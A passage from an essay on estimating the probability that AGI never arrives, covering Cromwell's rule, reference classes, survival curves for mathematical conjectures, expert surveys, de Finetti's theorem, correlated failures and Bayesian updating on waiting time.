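Few people would set q to 0 on purpose, but it is easy to do by accident. Davidson begins with Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year of research as a trial with an unknown but constant probability p of success. It assumes every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The probability of N failures in a row is then 1/(N + 1), which is about 1% after 100 years and 0.1% after 1,000, and approaches zero as N grows. Because the prior spreads its probability over a continuous range, the single value p = 0 gets none of it, so q is exactly 0 even if the forecaster never considered the question. To avoid this, the forecaster has to assign a separate probability to "never", as Davidson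 does in a later version of the model.

Lindley's rule makes an exception for logical truths and falsehoods, but we could use it to give the mathematical impossibility of AGI a credence of 0 only if we knew that AGI was provably possible, and nobody knows that. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm never settles on 0 for a statement unless the axioms refute it. Even a proof that AGI is possible would not justify setting q to 0, because q also includes bans, catastrophes and loss of interest, which logic does not rule out. q should be 0, or as near to it as our confidence in what we see allows, only after AGI has arrived.

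The rule also applies to q = 1. Bishop answered "never" and "zero", and Landgrebe and Smith say that no machine will ever achieve AGI. If they mean a probability of exactly 1, no machine could change their minds. They would have to conclude that even software that did every job as well as a person, and for less money, was not AGI.

Cromwell's rule doesn't specify how far a probability should be from 0 or 1, so one in a million satisfies it as well as one in five.

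## Getting the probability from past technologies or from expert polls

Cromwell's rule hardly constrains q. Forecasters who don't want to pick a value by intuition often get one by counting. Some list past projects that resemble AGI and calculate the share that never succeeded. Others poll experts and calculate the share who answer "never". Both methods give a share of a group, like a cure fraction, and forecasters still have to explain why it should also be the probability of a single event.

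### From a share of projects to a probability

With past projects, the argument goes:

1. AGI belongs to a class C of comparable projects.
2. A share f of the projects in C never succeed.
3. We know nothing else that bears on whether AGI will arrive.
4. Therefore q = f.

A doctor can reason this way about a new patient if the doctor knows only the disease and its stage. If a scan comes back, premise 3 fails, and the doctor should switch to the share among people with similar scans. There are usually enough such people to count.

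Premise 3 fails for AGI, because anyone who has heard of it also knows that human brains exist, that large companies are trying to build AGI, and that an AI model has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Like the doctor, a forecaster could narrow the class to projects that share these features, but AGI would soon be its only member.

### Which projects are comparable

In *The Logic of Chance*, the Victorian logician John Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen and helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both statistics could be true, but they lead to opposite advice on whether John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis, should move there. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

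AGI has many possible classes too, and some of them give extreme answers.

| Class | Share that never arrives | What a forecaster assumes by putting AGI there |
|---|---|---|
| Perpetual motion machines | 100% | AGI breaks a law of nature |
| Flying cars | Depends on what counts as arriving | AGI is possible but may never be practical |
| Proved theorems | 0% | Someone will succeed |

We know from the laws of thermodynamics, not from centuries of failed attempts, that the share of failures among perpetual motion machines is 100%. To put AGI in this reference class, a forecaster would need a similar argument that AGI is impossible, and that argument would make the class unnecessary. Among proved theorems, the share of failures is zero by construction, because a conjecture joins that class only when somebody proves it.

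Flying cars are a fairer comparison, but it's hard to say what their share is. Prototypes have existed since at least the 1920s, while cost, noise, fuel use and regulation have kept them out of ordinary traffic. Flying cars arrived long ago if one working vehicle is enough, but if they have to be common, they haven't arrived yet and still might.

A usable class, such as "machines that a scientific field set out to build", must select its members by features that someone could have checked at the beginning. This rules out perpetual motion machines and proved theorems as classes, but many others remain, and they won't all have the same f.

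The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too* (2007) that this problem affects forecasters whose q is a credence as well as people who define probability as a frequency. A theory that permits any consistent set of credences avoids the problem, but it gives us no reason to act on those credences. If the theory also requires credences to follow known frequencies, it has to specify which ones. Hájek's partial remedy is to treat every probability as conditional. The probability that AGI never arrives given that it is an ambitious machine can then differ, without contradiction, from the probability given that it is a piece of software. Hájek concedes that we still have to decide which of them to rely on.

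A forecaster could also average over classes. They might give 8% to AGI being like perpetual motion, 40% to it being like a kind of project that fails for good 30% of the time, and 52% to it being like things that always get built in the end. Then q = 0.08 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.3 + 0.52 × 0 = 0.20. This is a reasonable way to organise one's thoughts, but the weights are the forecaster's own credences and don't come from counting past projects.

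### Counting "not yet" as "never"

Even with an agreed class, premise 2 is hard to establish, because most lists of failed projects include some that haven't finished. In 1954 a team from Georgetown University and IBM had a computer translate several dozen Russian sentences into English, and predicted that machine translation would be solved within three to five years. It wasn't, and American funding largely stopped in the 1960s. A list of failed technologies drawn up in 1980 could reasonably have included machine translation.

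In survival analysis, an unfinished project is called censored. Mathematical conjectures show how much this matters, because the years in which they were posed and settled are usually on record. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, found dates for 144 of the conjectures listed on Wikipedia. By January 2012, mathematicians had settled 60 of these, and the other 84 were still open. A forecaster who treated the open ones as permanent failures would get f = 58%.

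But we would expect to see a share like that even if mathematicians eventually settled every conjecture. In Hisano and Sornette's simplest model, an open conjecture has a hazard of 0.01 a year, so the average wait is 100 years and nothing waits forever. They also found that the number of new conjectures had grown by about 2% a year, which means that most conjectures are fairly young. The ages then follow the density 0.02 exp(−0.02a), and a conjecture of age a is still open with probability exp(−0.01a). The expected share of open conjectures is

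∫ 0.02 exp(−0.02a) exp(−0.01a) da = 0.02/(0.02 + 0.01) = 2/3.

The fitted data excluded times shorter than 20 years, and 80 of the remaining 122 conjectures (66%) were open. So even when the true "never" share is zero, two-thirds of the entries on a list can look like failures.

This doesn't prove that the share is zero. Hisano and Sornette tried four families of distributions and could hardly tell them apart with so little data. None of the four allowed for a cured share, and a model with a modest one might have fitted just as well.

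Counting only successes can also cause an error in the other direction. In 2010 Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland used the waiting times of 18 solved problems to estimate a roughly 50% probability that someone would settle P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science, by 2024. Because their sample contained only solved problems, the estimated chance that a problem would never be solved had to be zero. Hisano and Sornette estimated 41% from a larger sample. A constant hazard of 0.01 per year gives the same probability over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem, to 2024. But by 2012, 41 of those years had passed without a solution, and the same hazard gives only 11% for the remaining twelve, which also passed without one.

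### A survival curve for conjectures

The research group AI Impacts made a Kaplan–Meier survival curve from a similar list of mathematical conjectures, treating the open ones as censored observations. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes how the group collected the conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when people had proposed and resolved them, and updated the list in 2020. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the result closely. On that curve, 55% of conjectures are still open after 100 years and 17% after 300. The Riemann hypothesis has been open for 167 years, which is not unusual, since 37% should last that long.

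The curve has no plateau and falls to zero at 750 years because the longest waiting time on the list belongs to a problem that was resolved. A Kaplan–Meier curve always ends at zero in that case, however many younger problems are still open. If the oldest problem were still open, the curve would end above zero. The drop to zero therefore doesn't show that mathematicians eventually resolve everything.

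The way the list was compiled also makes a plateau harder to find. Bergal suggests that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it. A question that a medieval scholar posed and nobody answered has probably dropped out of the record, and including such questions would have kept the curve higher. Other biases affect the half-life in less obvious ways. For example, very hard problems become famous because they are hard, and easy ones may never reach Wikipedia. The half-life of 117 years corresponds to a hazard of about 0.006 a year, compared with Hisano and Sornette's 0.01, although both teams started from Wikipedia.

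Both studies are also hard to apply to AGI because they count a disproof as a resolution. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős made a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and in May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample. The conjecture counts as an event after 80 years in a list of resolution times, but as a "never" in a list of proof times. A survival curve for proofs could therefore level off well above zero while the curve for resolutions kept falling. The arrival of AGI corresponds to a proof, so the relevant curve is the one for proofs, which neither study includes.

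That counterexample also shows how quickly the hazard can change. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), a Google DeepMind team reported in May that its AI agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each. At a hazard of 0.01 a year, mathematicians would have settled three or four of them in a year. The comparison is rough because many Erdős problems are more obscure than the conjectures with their own Wikipedia pages, but in November AI also helped to settle the Riemann hypothesis, which is famous. At the time of the article, a public database listed 565 Erdős problems as solved and 652, or 54%, as open. That percentage reflects how far mathematicians and their software had got by the summer of 2026, not the share of problems that will never be solved.

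Hisano and Sornette had warned about this kind of change years earlier. They thought growth in the number of mathematicians largely hid the true distribution of waiting times, and they concluded that the record was too short and unsteady for firm predictions.

### The classes Davidson chose

Davidson's 2021 forecast relied heavily on reference classes and was unusually open about how it used them. Davidson needed a first-trial probability, the chance someone in 1956 might have given that the first year of serious research would produce AGI. To choose one, Davidson considered several classes that AGI might belong to, including "ambitious but feasible technology that a serious STEM field is explicitly trying to build" and technology that transforms work and society. Davidson considered what probability would suit each class and settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

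When Davidson treated each calendar year as one trial, the probability of AGI by 2036 was 1% at the low end of that tenfold range, 4% at a middle value of 1 in 300, and 9% at the high end.

The classes give some evidence about how soon AGI might arrive, but almost none about q. The first class includes only "feasible" projects, which rules out impossible ones, and a technology can't transform society unless somebody has built it. So Davidson had to add the 10% or 20% for impossibility separately, by intuition.

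Davidson handled premise 3 cleverly, by making the forecast for an imaginary person who went into isolation in 1956 and received only yearly reports on the time, researchers and computing power that had gone into AI, along with the news that AGI had not arrived. That person would know little else. Davidson offered the result as a starting point for people who know more, and people in December 2026 know much more.

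### Experts who answer "never"

In March 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni arranged a poll of 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), all researchers with long records in the field. The only question was when they expected superintelligence, defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 people replied. None expected it within 10 years, 6 chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years, and 20 chose "never".

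Twenty out of eighty, or 25%, isn't a value of q for AGI, because superintelligence is a higher standard than AGI. A person could expect software to match an accountant or a chemist without expecting it to surpass the best human minds at everything.

The 25% is also the share of experts who chose "never", not the probability they gave it. An expert who was certain of "never" and one who merely thought it more likely than not would have ticked the same box. Suppose experts chose "never" only if they gave it a probability above 50%. The average probability across all the experts could then have been as low as about 0.25 × 0.5 = 12.5%, if those who chose "never" were barely above 50% and the rest gave it no chance. It could have been as high as 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5%, if those who chose "never" were certain and the rest gave it 50%.

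The wording of the question also matters. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, organisers asked the audience when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence, and 50 of 123 people, or 41%, said never. They also asked when we would understand the architecture of the brain well enough to simulate human thought, and only 14% said never. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports these results along with Müller and Bostrom's own survey, which produced the PT-AI comments from Bishop, Kuipers and others.

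In that survey, 170 people gave the years by which they thought the probability of machines that could do most human professions would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. For each probability they could tick "never" instead. This format is much more informative than Etzioni's. A person who gives a year for 50% but ticks "never" for 90% thinks that the probability will pass 50% but never reach 90%, so their q is between 10% and 50%. Two people ticked "never" for the 10% date, 7 for the 50% date and 28 for the 90% date. If everyone who ticked "never" for a lower probability also ticked it for the higher ones, the answers break down as follows.

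| Answer | People | Implied q |
|---|---|---|
| "Never" for all three probabilities | 2 | Over 90% |
| "Never" for 50% and 90% | 5 | 50% to 90% |
| "Never" for 90% only | 21 | 10% to 50% |
| A year for all three | 142 | 10% or less |

Taking the bottom of every range gives an average q of about 4%, and taking the top gives about 18%. Both figures leave out some of the ways AGI might never arrive, because respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

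Sandberg and Bostrom had already interpreted "never" answers this way in *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011), a poll taken at a small conference. They took two of the 35 replies to mean that human-level machine intelligence was impossible, and three to mean that the probability of it ever being developed was between 50% and 90%.

Even a careful survey can produce strange answers. Müller and Bostrom also asked which research approaches would contribute most to such machines, and 17.8% ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Yet only 4.1% thought the probability of such machines would never reach 50%. Perhaps some people thought the question about approaches covered only existing methods.

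Fortune (2025) reported that more than three-quarters of researchers in a 2025 AAAI survey doubted that scaling up current methods would lead to AGI. Someone can hold that view and still expect AGI by some other method, so this figure is not the share who think AGI will never arrive.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) comes closer to the mixture formula than any of these, because it treats whether AGI arrives and when as separate questions. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked its panel how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen if it did. It defined AGI as a system on sale that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost. The median probability among experts was 80%, and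 the median year was 2050. If AGI that arrives before 2100 has a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, the probability of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or about 40%, although the two medians may not belong to the same person.

For the median expert, the remaining 20% is closer to a ceiling on q than an estimate of it, because it also includes worlds in which AGI arrives in 2100 or later and worlds in which it arrives earlier but most of the panel refuses to call it AGI.

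### What medians and fitted curves leave out

The median is the middle answer, so it stays the same however extreme the answers at either end become. If 100 experts each name a year for AGI and 49 of them say "never", the median is still a year. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* summarises the institute's 2026 survey of national security professionals, in which the median respondent was 90% confident of AGI by 2040. That figure would be the same whether the people above the median expected AGI in 2045 or never.

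Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their medians. Their headline year for a 90% probability, 2075, is the median for the 142 people who named a year. If they had counted the other 28 answers as later than any named year, the median for all 170 people would have fallen about 60% of the way up the ordered list of named years, which is later than 2075.

The largest survey of AI researchers has a different problem, which is that its analysis assumes AGI will eventually arrive. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in 2025 by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports on 2,778 researchers who answered questions in late 2023. Each researcher gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve called a gamma distribution to each set of three, then averaged the curves. The total probability in a gamma distribution is always 1,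 so every fitted curve eventually approaches certainty. If a respondent believed there was a 20% chance that AGI would never arrive, the fitted curve could not include that belief.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found cases where fitting a curve to people's answers changed them drastically. One respondent gave a 90% probability by year 150, leaving 10% for later or never, but the fitted curve left only 0.02%. Respondents were also asked how many years it would be until machines had a 90% chance of being able to do every job. Adamczewski's tables show a mean answer of about a million years and a median of 100. A few people must have entered enormous numbers, and they may have meant "never" but had to give a number.

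The choice between a mean and a median has a similar effect. Adamczewski found that most respondents' curves put the probability that every occupation will be automated by 2500 close to 1. The median curve does too, but a sizeable group of sceptics keeps the mean well below it. Under the original method, which uses the mean, the probability doesn't reach 80% until 2843. The median hides the sceptics' answers, which matter most for estimating q.

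### Averaging the experts

If 25 of 100 experts are certain that AGI will never arrive and the other 75 are certain that it will, the median credence in "never" is 0 and the mean is 25%. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more influence to extreme views, but it is undefined for this group because any credence of 0 would make the result 0 and any credence of 1 would make it 1.

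Suppose some years pass without AGI, and the 75 had given that a 50% chance. There are two common ways to update the average.

**If every expert's weight stays the same**, the average credence in "never" stays at 25%, and would still be 25% after a thousand years without AGI. The 25 experts remain certain of "never", while the other 75 remain certain that AGI will arrive and move their dates back.

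**Reweight the experts by how well they predicted the wait.** The 25 had given it a probability of 1 and the 75 had given it 0.5, so

q = (0.25 × 1)/(0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.25/0.625 = 0.40.

Keeping the weights fixed means treating the wait for AGI as no evidence about which camp to believe. This is a fair way to report what a profession thinks, but a poor way to form one's own credence, because it ignores each camp's track record. Reweighting treats the two camps as rival hypotheses, one of which is true, and updates their weights by Bayes' theorem.

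Reweighting needs a starting probability for each camp, and this example bases it on the number of people in each, which is hard to justify. The 25 may all have been persuaded by the same argument, which would make their answers closer to one independent opinion than to 25. The people who reply to a survey may also not be typical of the field. Nearly two-thirds of the AGI conference attendees who received Müller and Bostrom's questions replied, compared with a tenth of the members of a Greek AI association. A forecaster who started by giving the sceptics a 10% chance of being right would now have q = 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or 18%.

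Experts also make predictions that can be tested long before anyone knows whether AGI will arrive. Respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it produced publishable theorems or solved a long-standing problem in mathematics. Within about three years, AI had done both mathematical tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, rightly points out that no expert has a track record on AGI itself.

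But the same review cites a 2025 survey in which one quarter of the experts put the probability that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. One of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was solved in November 2026. A forecaster who scores experts on that question should now multiply the first group's weight relative to the second's by 2.7.

Scores like these can outweigh the evidence from a long wait. Suppose that the 25 sceptics in the example had given such a proof a 30% chance and the other 75 experts had given it 81%, both on the condition that AGI had not yet arrived. (The survey doesn't show whether the people who doubted AI's mathematics also doubted AGI.) If the proof then appears during the wait, the sceptics' weight becomes 0.25 × 1 × 0.30 = 0.075 and the others' becomes 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.304. The credence in "never" is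 then 0.075/0.379, or about 20%, down from 25% before the wait.

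## Predictions for one event and for many

A forecaster with q = 0.2 should accept the same odds on AGI never arriving as on a randomly chosen patient being cured when π = 0.2. The two numbers lead to different predictions only when there are several outcomes, because it then matters whether they depend on the same unknown facts.

### A hundred attempts

Suppose that 100 teams each try to solve a hard problem, and that a forecaster gives each team a 20% probability of never succeeding. The forecaster could have reached that figure in at least three ways:

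- **Known share.** Each team has its own problem, picked at random from a huge collection. Everybody knows that 20% of the problems in the collection have no solution, and that teams eventually solve the rest.
- **Shared problem.** All 100 teams work on the same problem. The forecaster has a credence of 0.2 that it has no solution. If it has one, every team eventually finds it.
- **Unknown share.** Each team has its own problem from a new collection, and nobody knows what share of these have no solution. The forecaster's credences about the share follow a Beta(2, 8) distribution, a smooth curve with a mean of 0.2 and 90% of its probability between about 4% and 43%.

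| | Known share | Shared problem | Unknown share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that a given team never succeeds | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average number of teams that never succeed | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Standard deviation of that number | 4 | 40 | 12.6 |
| Probability that two given teams both never succeed | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.055 |
| Probability that all 100 never succeed | about 10⁻⁷⁰ | 0.2 | about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |

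With a known share, the number of teams that never succeed will almost always be between 10 and 30. With a shared problem, it is either 0 or 100, so it can never equal its average of 20. The standard deviation is √(0.2 × 80² + 0.8 × 20²) = 40.

One formula covers all three cases. For n teams,

variance = n × E[π(1 − π)] + n² × Var(π),

where E means the forecaster's average over the possible values of π, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The first term comes from differences between one team's luck and another's, and the second from uncertainty about π, which affects every team at once. For 100 teams the two terms are 16 and 0 with a known share, 0 and 1,600 with a shared problem, and about 14.5 and 145.5 with an unknown share.

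The second term grows with the square of n, so it doesn't average out as teams are added. With 10,000 teams, the fraction that never succeed has a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points if the share is known and about 12 points if it is unknown.

### After one team succeeds

Suppose one team solves its problem. If the share is known, the next team's probability of never succeeding is still 20%. If all the teams have the same problem, that probability falls to 0, because the first team has shown that the problem has a solution.

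If the share of impossible problems is unknown, one success is mild evidence that it is lower than the forecaster expected. Bayes' theorem updates Beta(2, 8) to Beta(2, 9), and the probability that the next team's problem is impossible falls to 2/11, or about 18%. After ten successes it would be 2/20, or 10%.

If the forecaster somehow learned that one team's problem had no solution, the probability that the next team never succeeds would stay at 20% with a known share, rise to 3/11 (about 27%) with an unknown share, and rise to 100% with a shared problem.

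### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

A forecaster's credences about a series of attempts are exchangeable if they depend on how many attempts never succeed but not on which ones. In the unknown-share case with three teams, the probability that only the first team never succeeds is 2/10 × 8/11 × 9/12, and the probability that only the second never succeeds is 8/10 × 2/11 × 9/12. Both are about 0.109, as is the probability for the third.

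Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independence. It requires only that the forecaster has no reason to treat one team differently from another. A doctor, for example, might regard patients as exchangeable until their scans came back. The credences are exchangeable in all three cases above, but the teams are independent only if the share is known.

In the 1930s the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that exchangeable credences about a series that could go on forever must have a particular form. The probability that k particular attempts never succeed and the other n − k do is

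∫ πᵏ(1 − π)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dF(π).

The forecaster must act as if there were a fixed share π, with the attempts independent given π, and F describes the forecaster's credences about π. With a known share, F puts all its weight on π = 0.2. With a shared problem, it puts weight 0.2 on π = 1 and 0.8 on π = 0. With an unknown share, F is the Beta(2, 8) distribution.

The theorem requires a series that could go on forever. Suppose the forecaster knows that exactly 20 of the 100 teams have impossible problems, but not which 20. The forecaster's credences are exchangeable, but one success raises each other team's probability of never succeeding from 20% to 20/99, or about 20.2%. No choice of F can produce this, because in de Finetti's formula a success never makes the next failure more likely.

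### Why the spread disappears for a single event

AGI's arrival is a single event. With n = 1 and k = 1, de Finetti's formula becomes ∫ π dF(π), which is the mean of π. All three versions of F have a mean of 0.2, as do infinitely many others, so they all give the event a probability of 0.2.

So a forecaster who says that the probability of AGI never arriving is "20%, give or take 10" has the same q as one who says "20%". The spread would matter if there were two separate events with the same unknown probability of never happening. If that probability were equally likely to be 10% or 30%, the probability that neither ever happens would be 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.05, instead of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

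The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a review of methods for estimating earthquake hazards, makes the same point with a coin. The result is random before the toss. Once the coin has landed and is hidden under your hand, the result is a fact that you don't know, but a rational person would accept the same bet at either time.

This applies to a spread in the probability itself, but a spread in the quantities used to calculate it can change its mean. In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) consider a structure that fails if the load on it exceeds its strength. Strength has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, while load has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. If engineers know these four numbers exactly, the probability of failure is 0.27%. If each number is uncertain by about 20%, the average probability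 is 2.2%, eight times as high, because the unfavourable values add more risk than the favourable ones remove. Someone betting on that one structure should use 2.2% and needs no further information about the spread.

### A hundred laboratories

The argument that AGI is bound to arrive because so many laboratories are trying to build it assumes that their failures are largely independent. Suppose there are 100 laboratories, and each has a 20% probability of never succeeding. If their failures are independent, the probability that they all fail is 0.2¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁷⁰. But if the 20% is a credence that AGI is impossible, and any laboratory would eventually build it if it were possible, the probability that they all fail is still 20%.

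Most people's reasons for doubting a particular laboratory are a mixture. It might run out of money or choose the wrong method, and it might be attempting the impossible. Let c be the credence that AGI is impossible, and let r be the probability that a given laboratory never succeeds if AGI is possible. If the laboratories are otherwise independent,

P(no laboratory ever succeeds) = c + (1 − c)rⁿ.

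This is the mixture formula again, with the number of laboratories in place of time. With c = 0.1 and r = 1/9, the probability that no laboratory ever succeeds is 20% for one laboratory, 11.1% for two and 10.1% for three. Adding more laboratories barely lowers it further.

The argument from numbers therefore holds for obstacles that affect laboratories separately, such as bad management, but it does not reduce c. Even (1 − c)rⁿ is too optimistic for real laboratories, because they use similar methods and hire one another's staff, so several are likely to make the same mistake. A worldwide ban would also stop all of them.

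A forecaster also has to distinguish q, the probability that AGI never arrives, from the probability that a particular laboratory never succeeds. AGI never arrives only if every laboratory fails, so the probability for a single laboratory must be at least q, and is usually higher.

### Components that fail together

Engineers face the same problem with backup equipment. A system with five pumps, any one of which is enough, fails only if all five do, just as AGI never arrives only if every laboratory fails. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) notes that since the Reactor Safety Study, a 1970s American study of nuclear plants, engineers have recognised failures with a common cause as a dominant reason such systems break down.

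The common cause can be a shared unknown rather than a physical connection. Engineers distinguish aleatory uncertainty, which comes from randomness, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the person building the model sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory otherwise. They warn that epistemic uncertainty can make random events dependent, and that an engineer who misclassifies it may miss this dependence. For example, two pumps in different cities have no physical connection, but if they share a design of unknown quality, the failure of one should make us more worried about the other.

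One event can involve both kinds of uncertainty. Fox and Ulkumen (2011) use the American raid on Osama bin Laden's compound as an example. Whether bin Laden was there was mainly an epistemic question, and whether the raid would succeed was mainly an aleatory one. For a single raid, the planners could use the product of the two probabilities. Ten raids on the same compound would have given them ten chances to succeed if bin Laden was there, but all ten would have failed if he lived somewhere else.

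In *Improved seismic fragility modeling from empirical data*, Straub and Der Kiureghian (2008) calculated the size of the effect for electrical substations in earthquakes. Transformers of one type share a design whose strength engineers can estimate only roughly from past failures, and transformers in one substation also go through the same shaking. In their example, a substation keeps working if at least one of its five transformers survives. For a fairly strong earthquake, treating the five as independent made the probability of losing all of them about 100 times too low.

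That factor of 100 includes both the shared shaking and the shared ignorance about the design, and more data on past failures would reduce only the ignorance. If the substation needs all five transformers, assuming independence instead makes the system look less reliable than it is, because correlated failures make it more likely that all five survive.

Li and colleagues treat one structure at a time, but their results allow a similar calculation for two. Suppose that two structures share the same four unknown numbers and are otherwise independent. The probability that both fail is then the average of the squared failure probability, about 0.28%, whereas multiplying 2.2% by itself gives only 0.05%. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) applies this to pairs of AI agents in which one reviews the other's work. If the two tend to fail on the same tasks, multiplying their failure rates understates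 the probability that both fail by the covariance between their failures.

Li and colleagues insist that engineers should keep epistemic and aleatory uncertainty separate. The National Academies panel was less convinced, because the classification depends on the model. One model of an American earthquake zone might treat earthquakes as random, while another treats them as the product of unmapped faults. The total uncertainty is about the same in both, but much more of it is epistemic in the second. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford-Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) also found that machine-learning researchers use the two terms incoherently, because two categories are too few for the quantities they want to describe.

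For predictions about several events, asking which unknowns the events share is more useful than asking whether the uncertainty is epistemic or aleatory. If 100 people each toss a coin and cover it, all the uncertainty is epistemic, but the coins are independent, so the number of heads will be close to 50. The five transformers fail together because they undergo the same shaking, which Straub and Der Kiureghian class as aleatory. Whether AGI is possible is an epistemic uncertainty that every laboratory shares.

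### An empty galaxy

The Fermi paradox is the puzzle that we see no sign of other civilisations even though our galaxy has so many stars. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that it comes mostly from ignoring shared uncertainty.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" starts with a toy model in which nine factors, multiplied together, give the probability that a civilisation arises at a given star. Each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2, with all values equally likely. If we replace each factor with its average, 0.1, the probability per star is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have about 100 civilisations on average, and the probability that it has none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

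Sandberg and colleagues then drew the nine factors at random many times and calculated the result for each draw. The average number of civilisations was still 100, but 21% of the galaxies were empty, because a few low factors are enough to make a civilisation extremely unlikely at every star. Half of the draws gave an expected number below about nine, but others gave thousands, up to about 50,000, which kept the average at 100.

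The result depends on all the stars having the same nine factors. If each star's factors were drawn separately, the probability of an empty galaxy would go back to 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, even though each star's probability would be just as uncertain as before. As with the laboratories, even 100 billion attempts don't make a success nearly certain if they share an obstacle.

The 21% comes from a range, 0 to 0.2, that was invented for the example, so it is not an estimate for our own galaxy. For a more realistic figure, Sandberg and colleagues collected published estimates of each factor in the Drake equation, the standard formula for the number of detectable civilisations, and recombined them at random. The median result was 100 civilisations and the mean was 53 million, but 30% of the combinations gave fewer than one. This method uses disagreement among scientists as a rough measure of their uncertainty.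 Scientists who read the same papers may agree more than the evidence justifies, in which case the true uncertainty is greater. Sandberg and colleagues think it is, and argue that current knowledge leaves the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins uncertain by at least 200 orders of magnitude.

### Insuring patients and betting on AGI

Suppose an insurer sells policies that pay $1,000 if a patient relapses. With a known cure fraction of 20%, each policy costs the insurer $800 on average (ignoring interest), and it charges $820. If it insures 10,000 patients, it collects $8.2 million and expects to pay out $8 million. The standard deviation of the payout is only $40,000, so the expected profit of $200,000 is very safe.

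Now suppose the insurer sells 10,000 policies at the same price, each paying $1,000 if AGI arrives, and that its q is 0.2. The expected profit is again $200,000. But there is an 80% probability that it will pay all 10,000 customers and lose $1.8 million, and a 20% probability that it will pay nobody and keep $8.2 million. Selling more policies at this price would increase both the possible loss and the possible profit.

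Insuring patients can also be risky if the insurer doesn't know the cure fraction. If its credences about that fraction follow a Beta(2, 8) distribution, the standard deviation of the payout on 10,000 patients is about $1.2 million, six times the expected profit, although the average cost of a single policy is still $800. The insurer can't rely on having many customers to make its total payout predictable, so it needs to charge more, hold more money in reserve or learn more about the disease.

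The chance of learning more can also affect a decision about one event. According to the National Academies panel, decisions should depend only on the mean probability if nobody expects to learn much before the project ends. Otherwise, the decision should allow for changes in the estimate. A building's owner may have to pay for expensive strengthening if the estimated hazard rises above a legal limit, but will gain little if it falls. Such estimates can change substantially. In Li and colleagues' example, five measurements of strength and load changed the 95% range for the failure probability from 0–16% to 0.4–24%.

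Two investors can both have q = 0.2 even if one expects a decisive argument next year about whether AGI is impossible and the other expects nothing new for decades. They should pay the same for a bet they must make today, but the investor who expects news should pay more for the option to wait.

For somebody with limited savings, the size of the stake matters as much as the odds. A bet might return $1.50 for every dollar if an event with an 80% probability happens, and nothing if it doesn't. A person with $100,000 who put $1,000 on each of 100 unrelated events like this would end up with $120,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $6,000, and would almost certainly make money. If they put all of it on AGI arriving, the average would also be $120,000, but they would end up with either $150,000 or nothing. Spreading the risk across shares in ten AI companies, a career that depends on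 AGI and a decision to stop paying into a pension would not help much if they would all turn out badly without AGI.

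## How the probability changes as time passes and AI advances

A bet on AGI may take centuries to settle, but the fair odds change in the meantime. Every year without AGI is some evidence that it will never arrive, and advances in AI can be evidence that it will. A forecaster can weigh both with Bayes' theorem.

### Updating on a wait

Suppose a forecaster starts with a probability q that AGI never arrives, and t years then pass without it. If AGI never arrives, a wait of t years was certain. If it will arrive at some time, the probability of waiting this long was S_u(t). With q_t for the forecaster's new credence in "never", Bayes' theorem gives

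q_t = q / (q + (1 − q)S_u(t)).

The denominator is the mixture formula for S(t), so the rule is just q_t = q/S(t).

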